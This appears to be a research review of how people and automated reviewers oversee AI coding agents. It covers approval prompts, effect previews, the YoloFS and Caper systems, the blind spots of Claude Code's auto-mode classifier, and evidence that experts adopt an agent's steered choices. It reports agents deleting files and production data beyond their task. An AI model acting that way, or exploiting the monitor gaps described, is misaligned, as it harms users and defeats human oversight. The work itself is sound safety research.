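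The third study tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in their wrong answer than people using the old display. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. As in the programming experiment, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the error.

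People also changed their minds about what they wanted while the agent worked. One participant noticed an error in the recipe list but decided it was acceptable. A researcher who scores results against the original instructions would count that as a failure of oversight, though the person may have settled for less.

### Choices with no wrong answer

Long work also contains decisions that a search for mistakes won't catch, because either choice is defensible. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) challenges the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. For the underlying paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (methods for estimating what a measure achieved) analyse data with Claude Code and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should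 expand or end its advice programme for farmers.

Four decisions came up on the way. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, the analyst had to choose whether to:

- measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost
- compare levels of yield or changes over time
- assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

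For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best truthful case for that option, and participants didn't know its preference was random.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option's share of the choices was therefore about 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But the final recommendation depends on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

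Participants often did not check these decisions at all. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the paper, in 39% of cases they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of cases, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a side. Even participants who had already chosen a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

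Their written explanations gave little sign of this influence. In them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Someone reading the finished report could not tell which decisions the analyst had thought about.

None of this proves rubber-stamping in the strict sense, because there was no fault to find. Participants may have weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing, and when two options are equally defensible, accepting a suggestion is a reasonable way to save time. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether people were persuaded or merely went along. The study also used a single task with made-up data, an agent told to argue for one side, and analysts who were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after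 the first 17 participants had started. An ordinary agent may argue less forcefully, but it still favors some options. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Following the agent also had benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. A person who carefully rechecked every agent-assisted analysis would find a serious flaw in about one of every 17, which is rare enough for a busy analyst to stop checking.

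### What nobody has measured about length

None of these studies shows how much the length of the work matters. Dissanayake's participants reviewed single functions and still missed most of the silent defects, so people can fail on short work too. Yu's group found that the median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so their data can't show how reviewers respond to larger ones. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's trace study complained about length, but the researchers changed the traces' length, content and layout together. In ordinary code review, files in larger changes receive fewer comments, but larger changes may differ from small ones in many other ways.

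The length of agent work may matter less than it seems if people mostly rely on general checks, such as running the project's tests. That takes one command whether the agent has changed 20 lines or 2,000, and tests that don't cover a fault won't reveal it at either length. Length would have more effect on people who read the code, since every extra line takes time and gives them another place to stop. The effect would depend on how reviewers work, and an average across all of them could hide it.

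A direct test would plant the same fault, with the same few lines around it, in a short change and in a long one padded with harmless code. Researchers would randomly give each reviewer one version or the other, along with some fault-free changes to measure false alarms. If reviewers caught 40% of the faults in the short version and 25% in the long one, the researchers would need about 150 reviewers per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No study described here had half that many people reviewing planted faults in finished work.

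A third group could review the long change in ten short pieces. Each piece would be easier to read in full, but the reviewer would have to give ten approvals, mostly for harmless code, and might grow careless before reaching the faulty piece.

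## Which ways of showing a request help people notice the danger?

A preview of a command's effects can reveal the deletion behind `npm run clean`, which an approver can't find even by reading the prompt carefully. But the best evidence for such previews comes from tests in which AI models were the approvers. Experiments with people have mostly tested ways of drawing attention to one part of a message, and these can backfire when the software picks the wrong part.

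### One command in five forms

The long build command could reach the developer in any of these forms (the number of photos is invented):

| Form | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Raw text | `cd ~/work/shop && npm ci && npm run lint && npm test && rm -rf dist coverage .cache ../photos && npm run build && ls -lh dist` |
| Plain-language description | Reinstalls packages, runs the checks, clears out old build files and makes a fresh build |
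| File differences | No changes |
| Preview of effects | Outside the project: deletes `~/work/photos` (1,240 files). Inside the project: replaces `node_modules` and `dist`, deletes `coverage` and `.cache` |
| Text with risky parts marked | `… && rm -rf dist coverage .cache ►../photos◄ && npm run build && …` |

(`node_modules` is the folder that holds the project's outside packages.)

The description gives the command's purpose but omits the damage, which is likely if the model that added `../photos` by mistake also writes the description. A separate explanation may help more. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Ctrl+E on some of Claude Code's prompts explains the command and its risk without running it. The handbook also advises users to ask which files a command touches and whether its effects can be undone, and both questions would draw attention to the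 photos. But an explanation based only on the words `npm run clean` would be a guess about what the command does.

Git would normally report "No changes" here. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that git doesn't track files outside the project and skips any that the user has told it to ignore, which usually include generated folders. File differences are much better at showing edits. If the agent had added the deletion to the `clean` script, the prompt for that edit would have shown the new line, and the approver could have refused it. The later prompt to run the script would have shown nothing unusual.

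A program has to work out what a command does before it can mark the risky part. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists several constructions that "run more than they show", such as a command whose name is stored in a variable, or Python code written inside a shell command. It proposes that a command should run without approval only if the software reads every character exactly as the shell would, and it reports that its own software doesn't yet meet this rule. A program that marks risky text would face the same difficulty, and an approver could mistake the unmarked parts for safe ones.

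The forms therefore differ in which dangers they can reveal at all:

| Form | `rm -rf ../photos` on its own | The long build command | `npm run clean` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Yes | Yes, if the approver reads that far | No |
| Plain-language description | If the writer mentions it | If the writer mentions it | Only if the writer has opened the script |
| File differences | No | No | Only in an earlier prompt, if the agent edited the script |
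| Preview of effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marked text | Yes | Yes, if the software recognises the path as risky | No |

The "yes" answers for the preview depend on it covering the photo folder. A preview limited to the project would miss the deletion, as git does.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports, mostly from the code-hosting site GitHub, of agents damaging or leaking files or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels. Each report could have several causes, and the user's review was one of them in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Six reports had both problems.

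An approval prompt can be uninformative because it shows too much or too little. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file, and Codex asked for approval of a script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterward to confirm the change. The command `python3 setup.py` shows too little, because it looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

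Perfectly clear prompts would have directly addressed only the 31 cases, about 11% of the total. In the other reports involving review, there was usually no prompt to read. The researchers argue that frequent, uninformative prompts push users into approving everything automatically. If so, better prompts would also prevent some of those cases. That is plausible, but a damage report rarely shows why someone changed their settings months earlier. We also can't calculate from these reports how often people catch harmful commands, since people seldom post about the ones they refused.

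The reports give a good reason to let people undo an action after it has run. In 83% of the reports that made clear when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately. Many people evidently recognise the harm once they see the result, when it is too late to refuse the command. Yet 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved damage that nobody could fully repair.

### Holding changes back for review

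The researchers built a file system called YoloFS that lets the user do this review before changes become permanent. When an agent's command writes to a file or deletes one, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the real file alone. The agent's programs work with the files as if the change had happened, so the work can continue. At the end, the user sees a list of files added, changed, deleted or renamed, and chooses whether to apply the changes. If the agent ran `npm run clean`, the photos would disappear from its view but stay on the disk, and the list would include their deletion.

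Undoing a change doesn't help once a password has leaked, so YoloFS also requires the user's approval before a command reads files they haven't already allowed. A prompt such as "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" shows the file (a private key for logging in to other computers) instead of the command that tries to read it, so an approver can refuse without having to understand a long script.

YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it go back to an earlier state. The researchers tested this with 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. For instance, a program meant to tidy the code's layout also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight.

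In the remaining three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a folder for release and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of releasing software. The researchers count these cases as correctable because the user could still reject the changes. But a program answered the prompts in their tests, so the results don't show how often a person would reject them. These three may be the hardest for people to notice, because the damage looks like part of the task, as the fourth folder does in the build command.

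The final list can also be long. When `npm ci` reinstalls a project's packages, it can replace thousands of files, and a user can easily miss one deleted folder among them. A user who stops reading partway through could still approve deleting the photos unless the software groups the changes and lists those outside the project first.

Reviewing changes at the end may still suit developers better than approving commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. YoloFS turns some of those approvals into something closer to the code review these developers already do. Asked what would make them give agents more independence, developers called for clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects in more than half of their responses. Salerno and colleagues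 likewise found that practitioners care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened.

With YoloFS, the agent also needed less input from the user, averaging 0.4 responses per task across 112 simple file tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without YoloFS. A program stood in for the user and always chose "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again", so these figures measure interruptions, not the quality of decisions.

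### Running a command before judging it

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that reviews the effects of every command separately. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, then runs the proposed command there without network access, records what it does, and withholds the output from the agent. A program condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords or similar data. An AI model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

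To test Caper, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a file it shouldn't have touched. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request, the same command and a harmless version of the tool. A good approver would block the harmful command and allow its twin. The researchers gave the same approving model different information:

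| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation with the agent | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More conversation made the model more suspicious of everything. Predicted effects prevented most of the harm, but the model still blocked more than half of the safe twins. Only observed effects allowed it to prevent harm without blocking much safe work. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and in 1.0% of the twins, which gives

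d′ = z(0.843) − z(0.010) ≈ 1.0 + 2.3 = 3.3

By contrast, TS-Guard, a safety model that judged the text, blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of the safe ones, so its d′ was zero.

These tasks suit Caper particularly well because all the harm was changes to files, which its report is designed to show. On SABER, an existing benchmark with 682 tasks and more varied harms, Caper's advantage was smaller. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 19.7% with no approval, and 14.8% to 21.2% with the six other systems. The 14.8% was for Claude Code's auto mode, but the researchers ran its reviewer on an OpenAI model, so the figure may not match the product as sold. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper and had designed a tool to behave well during the test.

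YoloFS did worse in Wu, Chen and colleagues' comparison than in its own evaluation. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. The researchers conclude that the judgment should come from outside the agent and before the change becomes permanent. Their comparison left out the person who reviews the changes at the end in YoloFS's design.

### What Caper implies for people

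One of Caper's lessons certainly applies to people. If a harmful command looks identical to a safe one, a person's ability to tell them apart (d′) is zero until they get more information, however well trained or rested they are.

People may not do as well as the model, even with the same information. The approving model processes the whole report every time, even after 200 harmless ones. A person may habituate to effects reports as they do to other prompts, and the rarity of dangerous requests would affect both kinds of prompt equally. People also need to understand what they read. In one task, Caper's report showed a database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The model blocked the command because this suggested lost data, and three tables had indeed disappeared. A developer in a hurry might notice the smaller file but not suspect lost data.

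When a weaker approving model received the observed effects, it blocked 4.9% of safe twins, down from 53.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. That rise was eight tasks and could be due to chance. Still, an approver who can't interpret a report may take it as reassurance and approve more requests, both safe and dangerous. Showing people the effects could then reduce needless refusals without catching more danger.

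A preview can also be incomplete. With the network off, `npm ci` would normally fail in the long build command, so the later deletion would never run and the report would list no deleted photos. This is safe in Caper, which keeps the result of the trial run and doesn't run an approved command again. In a system that tried the command on a copy and then ran it for real, the approver could see a harmless preview and then lose the photos. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a sandbox could allow downloads from package registries, which would avoid the problem here.

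### Making people look at the right field

Researchers have tested on people a cheaper idea, which is to leave the information as it is and force attention onto the part that matters. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, call such features "attractors". In their first experiment, 2,277 people recruited online believed they were reviewing games. One game's website displayed what looked like a Windows message asking to install software. For some people the publisher was "Microsoft", and for others it was "Miicr0s0ft". The clue was always visible, so only the design of the message differed:

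| Design of the message | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 0.1 |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 0.6 |
| Moving highlight, then a five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 0.7 |
| User has to type the publisher's name | 60% | 32% | 0.7 |

(The last column treats refusing "Miicr0s0ft" as a catch and refusing "Microsoft" as a false alarm.)

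With the ordinary message, people could barely tell the two publishers apart. The other designs roughly halved the risky installations and hardly affected the safe ones, so they helped people distinguish the two, as a permission prompt needs to, and didn't simply make them more reluctant to install anything.

Some people looked at the publisher's name and still installed the suspicious software. Of the 31 who installed it after typing the name, 23 could identify "Miicr0s0ft" afterwards, compared with only 9 of the 53 who installed it after seeing the ordinary message. Typing therefore mostly kept people from overlooking the name, but it didn't stop everyone who saw that the name was odd. In pilot tests, people who went ahead despite seeing it often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. An approver who has typed `../photos` could similarly assume that a backup exists.

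A second experiment, with 573 people, shows why a delay is a poor substitute. A game asked to access either a website cookie (a small file that a site stores in the browser) or all files on the computer. With an ordinary message, 57% allowed access to the cookie and 51% allowed access to all files. When people had to wait ten seconds after a moving highlight began, the shares fell to 24% and 19%. The formulas give a d′ of about 0.2 in both cases, so the wait seems to have made people give up on the game without helping them tell a harmless request from a dangerous one. These groups had only about 35 people each, but the researchers also concluded that the longer wait had no apparent value.

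### Do these features survive repetition?

Colour helped people who saw a message once. The experiment in which only 14% of people immediately noticed new text in a much-repeated message also tested whether attractors help. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran it with 872 people. The new text was an instruction to press "No" and finish early, in a field that had until then shown something irrelevant, such as how many messages people had dismissed. The share who followed it the first time depended heavily on the design:

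| Design of the message | Followed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Field in yellow on black | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a wait | 59% |
| User has to move the mouse across the field | 58% |
| User has to type the field's contents | 73% |

Colour had stopped working. People saw more of the ordinary and coloured messages because they dismissed them faster, but even among those who had seen only 22, just 13% responded at once to the ordinary message and 19% to the coloured one. A permission prompt that prints every path outside the project in red may therefore help for a day or two before people stop noticing the red.

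The test was harsh because the marked field had been useless until the moment it mattered. The more annoying designs also gave people a reason to look for a way out, which may exaggerate those designs' benefit. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), a better-controlled follow-up, compared people after few and many repetitions. Repetition weakened the ordinary message and some of the attractors, but not the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text.

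Forced interaction slows people down. Moving the mouse across the field took people about 37 seconds the first time, when they had to work out what to do. After practice it took under five seconds and added three or four seconds to each message. For someone who answers 100 permission prompts a day, that would add five to seven minutes if they left the prompts on.

Commands also pose a problem that these experiments avoided, because software would have to choose which part of the command the approver must type. The researchers chose an installation message because only one of its fields could reveal anything suspicious. The long build command has many parts, and if the software chose `dist`, the developer would pay close attention to the wrong folder.

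### When the mark is in the wrong place

Researchers have tested what happens when marks are wrong in radiology, where hospitals use programs that outline suspicious areas on breast scans. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied such marks with 24 people who had no radiology training but had learned to recognise one particular cancer. Of the 5,000 scans in the main condition, 100 contained it. A red box surrounded the cancer on 60 of these scans, was in the wrong place on 20, and was missing from the other 20. Some healthy scans also had a box.

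| Scans with a cancer | Missed |
|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box somewhere else | 14.8% |
| No box | 25.8% |
| A separate group who never saw boxes | 10.2% |

People who had learned to expect boxes missed an unmarked cancer more than twice as often as people who had never had any help. They apparently took the absence of a box to mean that a scan was safe. They also searched 5,000 scans, while the other group searched 1,000, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the gap.

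Across all 100 cancers, people with boxes missed 11.5% and people without them missed 10.2%. The boxes reduced misses among marked cancers but increased them among the rest, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the other miss rates stayed the same, the program would have to box more than about 69% of cancers correctly to reduce misses overall. The real threshold is probably higher, since people would rely more on a program that was usually right.

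Kunar and colleagues got a different result when people had to look for eight kinds of growth, four of them cancerous. When about 4% of scans contained a growth, people missed 3% of cancers when the box was in the right place, 24% when it was in the wrong place and 16% when there was no box. A separate group that never saw boxes missed 20%, so this time there was no sign that a missing box made people careless. But false alarms were much more common with boxes in use. The group that never saw boxes reported a growth on 13% of healthy scans, while the group with boxes did so on 32% of healthy scans that had no box and 47% of those that had one.

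The second result is more relevant here because harmful commands resemble the varied growths more than the single cancer. It suggests that marking commands could lead approvers to catch more harmful ones but also to refuse more safe ones. The first result still matters for `npm run clean`, because a program that marks risky text will leave that command unmarked, and an approver who has come to rely on the marks may approve it more readily than they would have without them.

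### Professionals and wrong advice

Experts also follow wrong advice. In one experiment, five radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether the patient needed a further scan. Half of the images showed lung cancer. In three of the sessions they received results that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had invented the results, which called four cancers normal and eight healthy images abnormal:

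| Advice the radiologists received | Missed the four cancers called "normal" | Flagged the eight healthy images called "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, which the hospital would supposedly keep on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, which it would supposedly delete | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists missed cancers they had almost always caught on their own. Each session had only 20 readings of the four cancers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a rise in misses from about 3% to between 21% and 33% is hard to dismiss. The researchers had chosen cases that radiologists would probably get right without help, which left more room for wrong advice to do harm. Alberdi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with breast scans. When the program failed to mark a cancer, 21%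 of readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it.

Boxes seemed to help even on the four missed cancers, which had no box because the supposed AI system had called them normal. They may have helped by saving the radiologists effort on other images. However, the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every image three times, so practice could also explain the improvement.

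A prompt that labels a dangerous command "low risk" is the closest equivalent for agents of a wrong "normal". It would give an approver a reason to trust a command they should doubt. A label that lists the files the software examined would be safer, because the approver could see, for example, that the software had not checked the script behind `npm run clean`.

### Formats tested on people who approve agent actions

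Only a few of the studies described so far tested people approving an agent's actions, and fewer still compared formats. People judged raw commands in Anthropic's planted-command study and Wauters's game, but neither varied the format systematically. Yan showed every group the same plain-language descriptions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether plain language helped.

Hossain and colleagues did compare formats. Each of their 80 volunteers saw one of four designs:

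| Design | What it added |
|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action |
| Action details | The exact inputs, such as the file and its recipient |
| Chronological log | The exact inputs, the user's rules and the agent's earlier steps in order of time |
| Linked consequences | The same facts as the log, organised around what the steps add up to |

In the `report.csv` example, the log includes the step in which the agent copied the raw invoice rows, but the approver has to find it and connect it with the user's rule. The linked design makes that connection for them. Both designs contain the same facts, so comparing them measures the effect of organisation rather than extra information. For each design, 20 people made a total of 120 decisions on harmful requests, so the study could reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 18 percentage points or more.

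The other formats have less direct support:

| Format | Who has been tested, and on what |
|---|---|
| File differences | Programmers reviewing finished code |
| Preview of effects | AI models approving commands, and agents checking their own |
| Marked text | People installing software, and people searching breast scans |
| Forced interaction with one field | People installing software and dismissing repeated messages |

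So the most promising format for revealing buried danger remains untested on the people who would use it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers on agent security and similarly found that researchers paid remarkably little attention to the limits of the people who oversee agents.

Forced interaction might work better combined with a preview of effects. On its own, it relies on software to guess from a command's text which part is dangerous, and a preview would remove much of that guesswork by showing what the command does. If a trial run of `npm run clean` deleted 1,240 files outside the project, the prompt could hide the routine changes and require the developer to type the folder's name, `photos`, before the deletion became permanent. The developer would then have to notice the folder, but would still need to know that it held the only copies of those files.

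## When is it worth asking a person to approve each action?

A permission prompt is worth showing if the harm it prevents, averaged over all requests, outweighs the time it takes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the approver catches as few dangers as Anthropic's testers did. A prompt that takes ten seconds to answer then saves time overall only if a dangerous request would set the user back more than about 20 hours of work. For routine coding, limiting what the agent can reach or having software review its commands will usually prevent more harm for less effort. But only the user knows what they wanted done, and no safeguard can determine that if they never say it.

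### What one prompt costs and saves

Let p be the chance that a request is dangerous, H the catch rate and L the loss if a dangerous request runs. Let t be the time it takes to read and answer the prompt, FA the false-alarm rate and R the cost of wrongly refusing a safe request. Asking is worthwhile when

p × H × L > t + (1 − p) × FA × R

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes ten seconds, and the approver catches 13.6% of dangerous actions. Only the catch rate comes from a measurement, and the people measured had little at stake. Ignoring wrong refusals, if a dangerous action would lose ten hours, each prompt saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × 36,000 seconds, or about 5 seconds, which is half the time it takes. If the loss would be 100 hours, each prompt saves about 49 seconds, roughly five times what it takes. The break-even loss is about 20 hours, but it rises to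 24 if the approver also refuses 3% of safe requests and each of those refusals wastes a minute.

The break-even loss changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Dangerous requests | 5% caught | 13.6% caught | 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.6 hours | 2 hours | 28 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 hours | 20 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 560 hours | 200 hours | 46 hours |

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many real requests are dangerous, so a developer can't tell which row applies. If the approver doesn't open the script that `npm run clean` runs, the catch rate is zero, and no potential loss is large enough to justify the approval prompt.

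The 13.6% may not come from ten-second reviews either. Anthropic doesn't report how long its testers took. If they answered in two seconds, the break-even loss would be only about four hours, because a careless glance takes little time even though it catches little.

The formula treats losses and time as if they all belonged to one person. In practice, the developer spends the ten seconds, while the shop's owner or customers may bear most of the loss, so a developer who reads only as carefully as suits them will read less carefully than the owner would want. An average also understates how much a ruinous loss matters. A shop that couldn't survive losing its customer database should pay more for protection than the formula gives, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back.

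A prompt can also cost far more than its reading time, because the agent waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes this wait in a model of an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. Another search is worthwhile while

cost of one more search < q × (η + w/a)

where q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's answer, 1/a is the average wait and w is the cost of each unit of waiting. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. An agent that asks for permission to run `npm test` while the developer is at lunch has the same waiting cost, and may lose an hour over a command that almost nobody would refuse.

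### Mistakes the agent can redo

Some errors do no harm beyond the time it takes to fix them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when to interrupt people to check for such errors. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most checked the final result, looked back for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Checking after every step takes time even when the steps are fine, while checking only at the end makes the error slower to find and leaves more work to redo. The model calculates the expected time for each possible checkpoint and works backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest schedule.

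In a simulated test with 48 people, this schedule cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The test had no group that approved every step.

The model assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check and that the agent can redo any step. In the small first study, however, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a photograph cannot restore it. The schedule is therefore a reasonable way to decide when to review ordinary work, but it is poorly suited to actions that could cause rare, permanent harm.

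### Reading only what a filter flags

A filter that passes on only suspicious requests leaves the approver with fewer requests to read, a larger share of them dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. Suppose also that the filter flags 89% of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's reviewer did with planted commands, and an assumed 1% of the safe ones. The approver then sees about 109 requests, of which 8.9 on average are dangerous. The dangerous share rises from 0.1% to about 8%, and at ten seconds per request, the reading time falls from 28 hours to 18 minutes.

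The approver should catch a larger share of dangerous requests when danger is this much more common. With a d′ of 2, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an approver using the best criterion would catch about 42% of them, up from 0.7%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the safe requests that a filter flags are the ones that look dangerous, so they are harder to tell apart from the dangerous ones.

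The rise in prevalence also depends on the assumption that the filter flags 1% of safe requests. If it flagged 10% of them, fewer than 1% of flagged requests would be dangerous. If it flagged 0.4%, about 18% would be.

Higher prevalence doesn't settle who should make the final decision, as this comparison shows:

| Arrangement | Requests a person reads | Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 | Safe requests refused |
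|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything and catches 13.6% | 10,000 | 1.4 | 300 |
| Person reads flagged requests and catches 13.6% | 109 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Person reads flagged requests and catches 60% | 109 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Filter blocks everything it flags | 0 | 8.9 | 100 |

(The last column assumes that the person refuses 3% of the safe requests they read, or 6% in the third row.)

A person who can overrule the filter can allow safe requests that it would have blocked, but can only reduce the number of dangerous ones it stops. In the third row, the person approves about 94 safe requests and 3.6 dangerous ones that the filter would have blocked. If each wrong block wastes a minute and each dangerous request wastes ten hours, the person saves about an hour and a half and loses 36 hours. Asking a person makes sense only if wrong blocks cause large losses, or if the person is very good at judging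 flagged requests.

On average, the filter also misses 1.1 of the ten dangerous requests. To find them, a person would have to read all 9,891 requests that the filter didn't pass on, of which about one in 9,000 is dangerous.

At the rates in Anthropic's study, having a person read each request is rarely worthwhile. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and testers refused only 6 of those 116. If auto mode is already running and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a ten-second prompt for every request it allows saves time only when each dangerous command caught would have wasted more than about 490 hours, or twelve working weeks.

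### Plans, rules, isolation and undo

Other safeguards avoid relying on someone to notice a danger in a stream of harmless requests. They also fail in different places:

| Safeguard | Long build command | `npm run clean` | Sending a password to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Helps only if the plan names the photo folder | Helps only if the plan describes the script | Helps only if the plan mentions it |
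| Rule about command text | Stops it if the rule covers paths outside the project | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the text shows the transfer |
| Sandbox limited to the project | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it only if the sandbox also limits the network |
| Undo | Restores the photos if it kept copies | Restores the photos if it kept copies | Can't recall the password |
| Automated reviewer | Probably stops it | Doesn't stop it without knowing what the script contains | Usually stops it |

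A user who approves a plan makes one decision per task, while thinking about what they want. This is a good time to correct a misunderstanding, but a plan to "clear old build files" would look equally sensible whether or not the later command included `../photos`.

A program can check every file access against a fixed rule, such as "read only inside the project folder", without judgement and get the same answer each time. Rules about the text of a command are weaker. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' tests of hidden damage, harm occurred in 71.6% of tasks with no approval and 69.6% with CARE, a rule-based checker that refers unclear cases to a model. Someone also has to think of the rules. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model produced only 71% of the rules needed.

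Isolation would stop all three forms of the photo deletion, even if nobody noticed them. But the limits are hard to keep tight. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users also widen limits over time by clicking "always allow", and Wang's group found only two systems with a way to narrow them again. The group attributes the deletion of a live database by Replit's agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that let the agent write to production systems during development work.

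Undo limits the damage from an error but doesn't make the error less likely. In Wu and Chen's tests of hidden damage to files, YoloFS, which lets the agent reverse its changes, cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 71.6% to 35.3%. On their broader benchmark, which includes leaks, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval. They attribute the difference to passwords and keys, which can't be taken back once an agent has sent them. The 1.5-point gap could also be chance, but the broader benchmark showed no sign of a benefit.

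These safeguards work better together than alone. A team could keep the agent inside its project folder, back up that folder, block unknown network addresses and ask a person only when the agent needs to go beyond those limits. Prompts would then be rare and involve actions that can do real damage, so a larger share would be worth ten seconds of reading.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that only read, and actions that match a user's narrow rules, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier model, which decides whether to block it. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

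The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Safe real actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

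The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff, since they would soon switch off a reviewer that blocked one safe action in twelve. These figures describe an earlier version. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a destination is public and whether a git command would discard unsaved work.

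The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a bad action as safe, or the results of tool calls, where hostile instructions usually appear. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made it worse at catching overreach. But without them, it can't check whether an agent found "job abc123" in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

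When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user therefore gets involved when something has probably gone wrong, which is a better use of their attention than approving routine commands like `npm test`.

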